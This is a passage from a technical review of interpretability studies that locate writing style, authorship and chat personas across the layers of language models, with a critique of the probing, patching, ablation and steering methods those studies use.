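Linear discriminant analysis uses $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, the weights given earlier for the most accurate linear classifier. Yet patching along this direction multiplied the odds by only about 1.3, compared with about 39 for the linear probe. Having too few training examples (400) to estimate $\Sigma$ for 2,048 numbers can explain at most part of this, because the effect was just 0.11 on the smallest model, whose activations have 128 numbers.

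A probe's effect also depends on how it is fitted. In a tuning test on the 70-million-parameter model, a probe without a penalty on its weights had an effect of 1.72, while the best penalised probe had an effect of 2.70. This may partly explain why probe directions did slightly better than differences of means here but much worse in Wu and colleagues' steering tests. The interventions also differ, since patching moves an activation only as far as another sentence's value.

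A direction can have a large effect even if the model doesn't use it. In the control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two verbs with "dog" and "give", which have nothing to do with the grammar. The trained direction still had a large effect, because training can produce a direction that forces almost any output. After they subtracted the control, the trained direction did worse than the probe. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for an author's style, where the output is a whole passage instead of one verb.

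Patching Pythia 1B also showed that grammatical information moves between words. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the opening "No" makes "any" a possible next word. This information was at "that" in early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. A patch at "that" would therefore stop working partway through the network, even though the information is still present at another word.

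The same thing could explain an early peak in *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated phrasing in prompts. It reports patching 1,034 pairs of prompts at each of a model's 28 layers and measuring the change in output by KL divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. Probes for the phrasing also worked best early, at layer 5. But a patch that covers the words that differ will have the greatest effect before later tokens have taken information from them, even if the model doesn't act on the phrasing until much later. KL divergence also counts every change in the output, including changes of subject and general disruption, so these numbers don't show where the model processes style.

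### Two ways of comparing authors in one encoder

Kulumba and colleagues did the most detailed patching study of authorship. Their versions of ModernBERT shared the same training texts and loss. The averaging version takes the cosine between the passages' average activations, while the token-by-token version finds the best match in the candidate passage for each token of the anchor passage and adds up the similarities:

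$$s=\sum_i\max_j\ \cos\!\left(h_i^{\text{anchor}},h_j^{\text{candidate}}\right)$$

A third version, which first averages tokens in pairs, found 50% of the right passages in its first 20 results. The token-by-token version found 49%, so this small amount of averaging did no harm. E5, the off-the-shelf encoder, found 17%, more than the averaging version (12%), even though it had no authorship training.

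The probe results, by contrast, were nearly identical even for single features. For mean word length, the best $R^2$ was 0.575 in the averaging version, 0.580 in the token-by-token version and 0.576 in E5. For the frequency of "we", it was about 0.50 in all three. Every probe used the mean of the token activations, so these results don't show that the versions contain the same information. The probes would have missed anything the token-by-token version had learned that averaging destroys.

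For patching, the researchers used 148 triplets of passages from scholarly papers. Each triplet has an anchor passage, a second passage by the same team of authors, and a third by a different team. Each passage is about 130 tokens long, and the second and third differ in length by at most five tokens.

| Triplets | The wrong passage | Ranked correctly, averaging | Ranked correctly, token by token |
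|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | same field, no shared authors | 45 | 49 |
| 50 | at least one shared author | 28 | 32 |
| 48 | anchor's field, while the right passage is from another field | 42 | 46 |

They patched only the triplets that each version had ranked correctly. Percentage recovery was unstable, so they mainly used what they call rank recovery, the share of triplets in which the right passage still scored higher after patching. Chance is 0.5. They treated authorship as decisive from the first layer where rank recovery exceeded 0.75, which was layer 10 with averaging, layer 16 with token-by-token comparison and layer 15 with pairs of tokens.

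Kulumba and colleagues count 23 layers in ModernBERT, but *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the model, lists 22 for the 149-million-parameter version. Kulumba and colleagues number their layers from 0, so the extra one is almost certainly the embedding output. If so, layers 10 and 16 are 45% and 73% of the way through the model.

It is less clear what happens at those layers. As noted earlier, replacing every token's activation would give full recovery at any layer, but the published curves don't show this. The averaging version is even harder to explain, because the one the researchers patched also combines activations from all layers before averaging. If they replaced everything from layer 10 onwards, layers 0 to 9 would still contribute the wrong passage's activations. Recovery should therefore fall as they patch later layers, but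 it rises.

The direction of the patch is also ambiguous. The paper defines it as putting the right passage's activations into a run on the wrong one, but predicts that patching early layers will "destroy" the signal and attributes low scores to "corrupting" layers. If the patch restores activations, a high score at layer 16 means those activations are sufficient. If it corrupts them, a high score means damage at layer 16 no longer affects the ranking. On either reading, something changes about six layers later in the token-by-token version, in all three groups of triplets. This difference is more credible than the claim that authorship "consolidates" at a particular layer.

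Rank recovery can also make a gradual change look abrupt. A triplet counts as fully recovered as soon as the right passage is ahead by any amount, so if most triplets reach that point at similar layers, the curve will jump even though the scores rise steadily. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends reporting at least one continuous measure for this reason. Kulumba and colleagues report the absolute change in score, which was about ten times smaller for the averaging version. But a cosine can't exceed 1, while the token-by-token score, as they define it, is a sum over about 130 tokens, so much of this difference may come from the scales of the two scores.

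### Why averaging might act earlier

Kulumba and colleagues explain the six-layer gap by the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each token's activation. With averaging over $m$ tokens, the gradient for token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}=\frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\partial\cos(\bar h^{\text{anchor}},\bar h^{\text{candidate}})}{\partial\bar h^{\text{anchor}}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $j$, so a revealing comma and an uninformative noun get the same adjustment. The encoder has to arrange its activations so that averaging preserves the author's habits, and the researchers predict this to happen in an early or middle layer. They argue that in the token-by-token version, only tokens that are another token's best match get a gradient, so the encoder can keep refining individual tokens until late layers.

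The argument has gaps. Under the score's formula, every anchor token has a best match and therefore gets a gradient, so only candidate tokens can go without one. The formulas also describe the activations that enter the score, and the encoder could still prepare those for averaging in its last layer. Shuffling the token vectors leaves both scores unchanged, contrary to the researchers' claim that averaging loses word order while token-by-token comparison keeps it. Both versions depend on the layers below to put information about word order into those vectors.

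Eight snapshots from during training fit the explanation better. In the averaging version, recovery was at first concentrated in the top layers. The layer at which it rose then moved down to 15 by step 3,000, 13 by step 10,000 and 9 at the end. The token-by-token version had a brief spike at layers 5 to 10 around step 1,500, which the researchers attribute to matching identical words. By step 5,000 the spike had gone and recovery was concentrated from layer 19 upwards. These curves use only the first group of triplets and the unstable percentage measure, so the general movement is more reliable than the exact layers.

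The researchers acknowledge that they tested one backbone and that their sample can't separate differences of one or two layers. The 148 triplets come from only ten teams of authors, so they are not independent tests. Because ModernBERT is an encoder, the experiment also can't show at which layer a decoder uses style to choose its next word.

### Removing neurons from GPT-2

A neuron here is one of the numbers a feed-forward block computes internally before adding its output to the residual stream. GPT-2 Medium is a decoder with 355 million parameters and 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, each with 4,096 neurons. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar looked for neurons that respond differently to Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and to a GPT-4 imitation of the same length, then set some of them to zero while GPT-2 generated text.

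The paper gives no measurements to support its claim that layers 0 to 15 barely distinguish the two texts. The 32,768 neurons it studies are exactly those in layers 16 to 23, which Enkhbayar chose because of earlier research, so the paper is not evidence that style is absent from the first 16 layers.

The effect sizes are also inconsistent. The paper's text gives the figures cited earlier, a maximum of 1.4 standard deviations and an average of about 0.1, but its tables give a maximum of 3.12 (at layer 21), an average of 0.45, and 853 neurons above 1. With 156 segments of Melville and 153 of GPT-4, a difference must reach about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level. If 83% of the neurons differ significantly, the average size of the differences must be at least 0.18, so the text's 0.1 can't be that average.

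The significance test has a deeper problem. The paper describes 512-token segments that overlap by 128 tokens, but 156 such segments would need about 60,000 tokens, far more than a 14,000-word story contains. If each segment instead starts 128 tokens after the last, 156 segments need about 20,400 tokens, which is plausible. Neighbouring segments would then share three quarters of their text, and the story would contain only about 40 non-overlapping segments. The paper also states a threshold of about $10^{-8}$ to correct for the number of neurons tested, but it uses 0.05 to count its 27,122 significant neurons.

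The corpus has only one text on each side, which no correction would fix. The neurons may distinguish Melville from GPT-4, but they may also respond to this story's content, to human writing or to 19th-century English. One passage that the paper presents as Melville's isn't in his words. In it, Turkey, a clerk, displays "a peculiar habit", whereas Melville introduces him as "a short, pursy Englishman of about my own age". GPT-2 also appears to have memorised part of the story. In the paper's example without any intervention, it continues the opening with a sentence very close to Melville's own about law-copyists.

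The removal experiments used a style score that combines short words, sentence length and commas. Without ablation it was 0.793. Enkhbayar then removed increasing numbers of neurons from layer 21:

| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | about 0 |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

He concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose may interfere with writing it. But a rambling sentence made of short words and commas would also score high, and the sample texts in the paper come from steering, not from ablation. In another test, he removed neurons from one, two, three or four layers, and the score fell each time, by 1.8% to 20.7%. With only three prompts and random sampling, changes of this size could be mostly noise.

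A control with randomly chosen neurons would have helped. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) describes such a test, which compares removing selected neurons with removing matched random ones on 100 examples. For some neurons, it also replaces the activation with its average on text in another language instead of with zero. The equivalent for style is the neuron's average on other authors' texts. Using an average is less disruptive because setting a neuron to zero can produce activations that never occur on ordinary text, as *reward-lens* warns.

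### Attention heads that control a persona

Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found three heads that strongly influence chat personas in each of two mid-size models. In Qwen2.5 7B they are heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20, and in Llama 3.1 8B they are heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14. These models have 28 and 32 heads per layer, so the head numbers must start from 1, although many programs count from 0.

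The researchers first had each model answer questions under system prompts that asked for a persona and under neutral ones. They used six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser". The difference between the average activations gave a persona vector for each component. If $v_i$ is the part that head $i$ contributes to the layer's attention output, and $v$ is the sum over all heads, the head's score is

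$$c_i=v_i\cdot v,\qquad \sum_i c_i=\|v\|^2$$

A head's share of the total is $c_i/\|v\|^2$, which is negative if the head reduces the total. In each model, the same three heads had high scores for all six personas.

Izawa and colleagues then set heads to zero in Qwen while a system prompt asked for a persona. Removing the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, one after another, sharply weakened the persona, as rated by GPT-4.1 mini, while removing random heads did not. Coherence and general knowledge stayed about the same. The GPT-2 study lacked this random-head control, and the result is good evidence that the model uses the high-scoring heads for personas. It doesn't quite support the claim that three heads govern personas independently, since the full drop came from removing heads in three layers.

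Steering only the three heads in layer 20 also did less damage to the text. For the humorous persona in Qwen, it gave an average trait score of 60.7 out of 100 at acceptable coherence, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feed-forward block. Across all personas, steered both towards and away from the trait, the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

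The researchers call these "style modulation heads", but most of the personas concern what the model says as much as how it says it. An evil answer, for example, has different content from a helpful one. The heads may also carry the system prompt's instruction forward to the answer, in which case removing them would weaken any persona the prompt asks for. Steering them worked under neutral prompts too, so they can do more than pass on an instruction. But a model continuing a Melville passage has no instruction to follow, and may pick up the style through other heads.

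Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B. They tested no models below 7 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 1B has only 512 heads, so a researcher could remove each one in turn while the model continues passages by Melville and Conrad, and check whether the same heads matter for both authors.

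## Comparing small models with much deeper ones

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with 16 to 36 layers, while the largest language models with published designs mostly have between about 60 and 130. To apply the evidence to a larger model, a researcher has to know which layer of that model corresponds to, say, layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B.

### How many layers models have

| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation |
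|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 2,048 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 2,560 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 61 | 7,168 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 2020) | 96 | 12,288 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 |

A model with more parameters doesn't always have more layers. Qwen3 1.7B has 12 more layers than Llama 3.2 1B and the same number as Qwen2.5 7B. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but 19 fewer layers, because most of its parameters are in alternative feed-forward blocks, only a few of which run for each token.

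Some research models are far deeper. DeepNet, a translation model that Microsoft researchers described in 2022, has 1,000 layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose the depth of their closed models, so outsiders can't compare them.

### Converting layer numbers

Several results from earlier sections can be converted to relative depth. Alshomary and colleagues probed a six-layer encoder for syntax, and Laubrock probed for AI authorship at a depth fixed in advance. Popp and colleagues steered Qwen3 4B towards individual authors, Izawa and colleagues located persona heads in two mid-size models, and Kulumba and colleagues patched ModernBERT.

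| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer RoBERTa | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | probes (syntax) |
| Models of 4 to 12 billion parameters | fixed in advance | 0.67 | probes (human or AI author) |
| Qwen3 4B | 18–20 of 36 | 0.50–0.56 | steering (author style) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 of 28 | 0.71 | steering and ablation (personas) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | steering and ablation (personas) |
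| ModernBERT | 10 and 16 of 22 | 0.45 and 0.73 | patching (authorship) |

The rows cover different properties and mix evidence that a property is readable, steerable or used, so averaging these figures would not show that style sits a little past the middle.

Even two ways of changing the same model can give different depth profiles. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 14B towards an unsafe persona. Steering a middle layer produced the most unsafe answers, and steering early or late layers produced far fewer. The study also fine-tuned one block of layers at a time and measured how strongly the persona carried over to subjects outside the training data. This carry-over fell almost steadily as the block moved deeper, but with steering it showed no consistent trend with depth.

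### Where relative depth misleads

Numbering is the simplest source of error. "Layer 20" of Qwen2.5 7B has a relative depth of 20/28, or 0.71, if the first layer is layer 1. If the first layer is layer 0, it is the 21st layer and its relative depth is 0.75. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, counts from 0 and uses

$$\delta_\ell=\frac{\ell}{L-1}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, which gives 0.74. An error of one layer shifts relative depth by $1/L$, so it matters more in small models. The shift is 0.06 in Llama 3.2 1B and less than 0.01 in Llama 3.1 405B.

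Papers don't always stick to counting from 0 or counting from 1. An appendix table by Izawa and colleagues lists both head 0 and head 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, although each layer has only 32 heads. If their layer numbers are also uncertain by one, the 0.44 in the table could be 0.47.

The best layer for steering can also fall at different relative depths in models of similar size. Raj looked for it in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scanning every layer and then trying several steering strengths at the nine layers around the best one. For seven behaviours that are not styles, such as sycophancy and refusal, the best relative depth was between 0.35 and 0.52 in two Llama models and Mistral 7B, which all have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was between 0.63 and 0.70.

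*PERSONA* (2026) found something similar for personality traits in Qwen2.5 7B. Of layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, layer 20 had the highest average trait score, 71.4 out of 100, and was best for eight of ten traits. The test skipped four layers between each pair, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. It also used the same coefficient at every layer, which may favour later layers, since Subbiah and colleagues' vectors for this model were about twice as long at layer 20 as at layer 16. Still, together with the persona heads at layer 20, these results suggest the best steering layers are later in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B. We can't tell whether training or the shape of the network is responsible.

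Models also differ in width, so a probe on Llama 3.3 70B has four times as many weights as one on Llama 3.2 1B. The larger probe can use more information but also overfits more easily. Models with different tokenizers may split the same passage differently, which changes what a last-token probe measures.

### How deep models use their layers

Relative depth counts every layer as an equal step, but some layers change the residual stream much more than others. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten arithmetic word problems. They divided the length of the vector each layer adds by the length of the residual stream vector it adds to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

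Some decline is expected. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After $\ell$ layers, the residual stream has length $\sqrt\ell$, and the next layer's relative contribution is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

This value is 0.35 halfway through a 16-layer model and 0.16 halfway through an 80-layer one. A typical layer in a deep model therefore makes a smaller adjustment, even at the same relative depth. But this formula gives a smooth decline, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop in the middle.

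The researchers also skipped one layer at a time. When they skipped a layer in the second half only for earlier tokens, the computation at later tokens barely changed, apart from some layers at the very top. The second half still mattered for the prediction at the current token. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information from the text, while the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

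If this holds for style, patching and steering should depend on depth in different ways. Suppose we replace the activations of a passage written in a clipped style with those of a winding one, then measure the style of the next sentence. The patch should lose most of its effect past the middle layers, because later tokens take little information from the upper layers of earlier ones. Steering applied to each new token could still change the model's word choice at those layers. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on style, and models may use their layers differently for arithmetic problems than for prose.

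Csordás and colleagues then asked whether a deeper model computes new things or does the same computation in smaller steps. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of each layer of Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28. The predictions were best when the two layers had about the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model matched best with layers around 24 of the large one. This suggests that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

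This is the best support for relative depth as a scale, but it comes from one pair of models. Both models start from token embeddings and end with a prediction, so some match at the two ends is expected, and the match in the middle is more informative. The prediction error also covers the whole activation. An author's habits may account for so little of the activation that they could appear at quite different depths in the two models without changing the overall pattern.

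The last layer is a poor default for comparing models. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), an intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task of a text-embedding benchmark, by 2% to 16% on average. The best layer was often near the middle. The best layer for style may be later, because these tasks mostly concern meaning and Sarfati and colleagues' last-token probes for novels did well in deep layers.

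### Style in mid-size models

Two studies of mid-size models seem to disagree about whether style becomes clearer in later layers. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present StyleVector, a method for Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers. They took headlines, paper titles and tweets by individual users and had GPT-3.5 write a neutral version of each from the same input. A logistic probe for each user then separated the user's texts from the neutral ones. The probes' average AUC was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth.

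Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the whole network encodes users' styles. But all the positives came from people and all the negatives from GPT-3.5, so the probes may have detected machine writing instead. The high AUC in the earliest layers adds to this suspicion. The steering vectors used the last token, and if the probes did too, their input in those layers contained little information beyond the last token itself. People and GPT-3.5 may end headlines differently, for instance with or without a full stop. Other users' headlines on the same subjects would be better negatives.

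Their style vectors are differences of means between the same two kinds of text. Steering worked best from around layer 15 onwards, a relative depth of 0.47. They measured success by ROUGE-L and METEOR, which count words shared with what the user actually wrote. Steering raised ROUGE-L from 0.251 to 0.283 on tweets, but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 on abstracts.

One of the study's examples shows why higher overlap needn't mean a better imitation of the user. Asked for a headline about children's safety online, the unsteered model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", and the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The steered version resembles the user's own headlines, but it also looks more like a headline in general. A vector from a different user might have had much the same effect, and the study doesn't report testing one.

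Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, found that style was spread more evenly across the layers of Qwen1.5 14B Chat, with no layer dominating. Their method, StyliTruth, is meant to change a model's style without making its answers less truthful. They used about 4,000 questions, each with an ordinary answer and one in Shakespeare's style, and a similar Chinese set based on the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They probed the output of each attention head at the last token rather than the residual stream. Heads sensitive to style appeared throughout the network, while heads sensitive to truthfulness were most accurate in the middle layers.

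Both patterns can be right, because the residual stream accumulates what the heads add. Suppose each layer adds independent evidence about style with a sensitivity $d'$ of 0.3. After $\ell$ layers, the combined sensitivity is $0.3\sqrt\ell$.

| Layer | AUC from this layer's contribution alone | AUC from the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

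A flat curve for heads is therefore compatible with a rising curve for the residual stream. The curve could also be flat because the task was easy. A few archaic words such as "doth" are enough to recognise imitation Shakespeare.

Shen and colleagues found that some heads were sensitive to both style and truthfulness, and that the two directions overlapped more in these heads than elsewhere. They removed the overlap before steering. With Shakespeare's style, 39% of the answers were then both truthful and informative, compared with 14% for steering by a plain difference of means. Comparing models only on style would miss this kind of damage to the answers, and the damage may differ with model size.

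*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) offers a rare comparison of two model sizes in one family. It lists the layers used to steer Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) towards following various instructions, some of which concern simple surface features of style.

| Instruction | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Use words in capitals with a set frequency | layer 10 (0.38) | layer 15 (0.36) |
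| Write everything in capitals | layer 12 (0.46) | layer 27 (0.64) |
| Write everything in lower case | layer 18 (0.69) | layer 24 (0.57) |
| Use a set number of bullet points | layer 16 (0.62) | layer 9 (0.21) |
| Highlight a set number of sections | layer 13 (0.50) | layer 39 (0.93) |

Only the first row is close to what relative depth would predict. For most of the other formatting instructions, the layer is exactly halfway through both models, which looks more like a default than the result of a search. A chosen layer may also be barely better than its neighbours. The table is therefore weak evidence against relative depth, but it is a reason not to convert a single best layer from one model to another.

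### Personas and style in larger models

Izawa and colleagues extended their search for persona heads to Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, which both have 48 layers. The persona vector changed direction sharply at one layer in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the larger models had no such clear transition. In Gemma, steering the attention output worked at layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 (relative depths of 0.38 to 0.58). In Qwen3 30B, it worked at layers 27, 32 and 39 (0.56 to 0.81), and the best layer depended on the persona.

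The researchers suggest that larger models have room to spread a function over more layers. But both models also differ in architecture from the earlier two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Gemma 3 normalises activations at additional points, and Qwen3 30B uses alternative feed-forward blocks, as DeepSeek-V3 does.

No one seems to have published a layer-by-layer study of authors' styles in a model with 70 billion parameters or more. The closest probe result is probably from Yao and colleagues, who studied rhetorical questions in Llama 3.3 70B, but it covers only one stylistic habit, and they tested no small model for comparison.

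In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as 275 characters, such as a bard or a reviewer. For each model, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation for these characters from the average for the model's usual assistant persona. When they used this vector to steer strongly away from the assistant at a middle layer, Llama and Gemma began to write theatrical, mystical prose. A middle-layer vector can therefore change how a 70-billion-parameter model writes, though here the character changed as well.

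To keep models in the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(v\cdot h-\tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a minimum score. If $\tau$ is 5 and an activation's score is 3, the formula adds $2v$ to raise the score to 5. A score of 7 would stay the same. The best results came from capping layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama (relative depths of 0.70 to 0.89) and layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen (0.72 to 0.83). This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores.

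These bands are later than most in the conversion table, but the researchers chose them to balance safety against general ability. Capping also acts on many layers at once and changes only activations that score too low, which leaves most of them alone. So the result doesn't mean that style or persona moves to later layers as models grow.

Lu and colleagues also found that asking a model to write in a specific author's voice tended to move it away from the assistant end. An author's direction in a chat model may therefore include a general shift away from the assistant, and anyone comparing model sizes would have to separate that shift from the author's own habits.

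### A fair comparison

To find out what depth changes, the models should come from one family and process the same texts, with the same pooling and probe. Sarfati and colleagues did test Qwen3 14B, but on different novels from those they used for the small models. Llama offers a wide range of sizes, but Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model and training them partly on larger models' predictions. If their layers match those of a larger Llama, inheritance could be the reason. Qwen2.5 is a better choice:

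| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5,120 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 8,192 |

The 1.5B and 7B models have the same depth but different widths. The 14B and 32B models have the same activation width but different depths, although the 32B model's feed-forward blocks are also larger. These two pairs help separate the effects of depth and width.

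Memorisation is likely to increase with model size, and it was already a problem in Hicke and Mimno's 8-billion-parameter model. The researcher should therefore ask every model to name each excerpt's author, and should exclude any excerpt that even one model recognises. Otherwise, the larger models may seem to detect style better only because they have memorised more books.

Reducing every model's activations to the same number of principal components, such as 64, gives every probe the same number of weights. But it may discard more of a large model's information, so the full activations are worth testing too. The probes should be scored at the same relative depths in every model, such as at the layer nearest each tenth of the network, so that deeper models don't get more chances at a lucky score. If every level were scored in the earlier example, with 600 test excerpts and independent errors,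 the best level would average 93.0% in an 80-layer model and 92.2% in a 16-layer one.

Comparing steering across models requires the same controls for strength and fluency as comparing layers within one model. Steering one layer at a time is also best, because a band of three layers covers 11% of Qwen2.5 1.5B but less than 4% of the 72B model.

Cosine similarity can't compare style directions from models of different widths, because the vectors have different numbers of dimensions, but the directions' scores on the same texts can be correlated. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison with their characters and found that the main component of variation ordered them nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. For the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56. If the Melville directions in a small and a large model both pass the checks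 for topic and rank new excerpts alike, they probably measure much the same thing.

Suppose the mean-pooled probe for authors reaches its plateau at layer 7 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a relative depth of 0.25. If larger models spread the same computation over more layers, the plateau should begin around layer 12 of the 14B model, layer 16 of the 32B and layer 20 of the 72B. If reading the style takes a fixed number of layers, the plateau should begin at layer 7 in all of them, a relative depth of only 0.09 in the 72B. Both ideas predict layer 7 for the 7B model, which has as many layers as the 1.5B, so a different result there would point to width or training as the cause. With only one trained model at each size, a trend across all six would be more convincing than a difference between any two.
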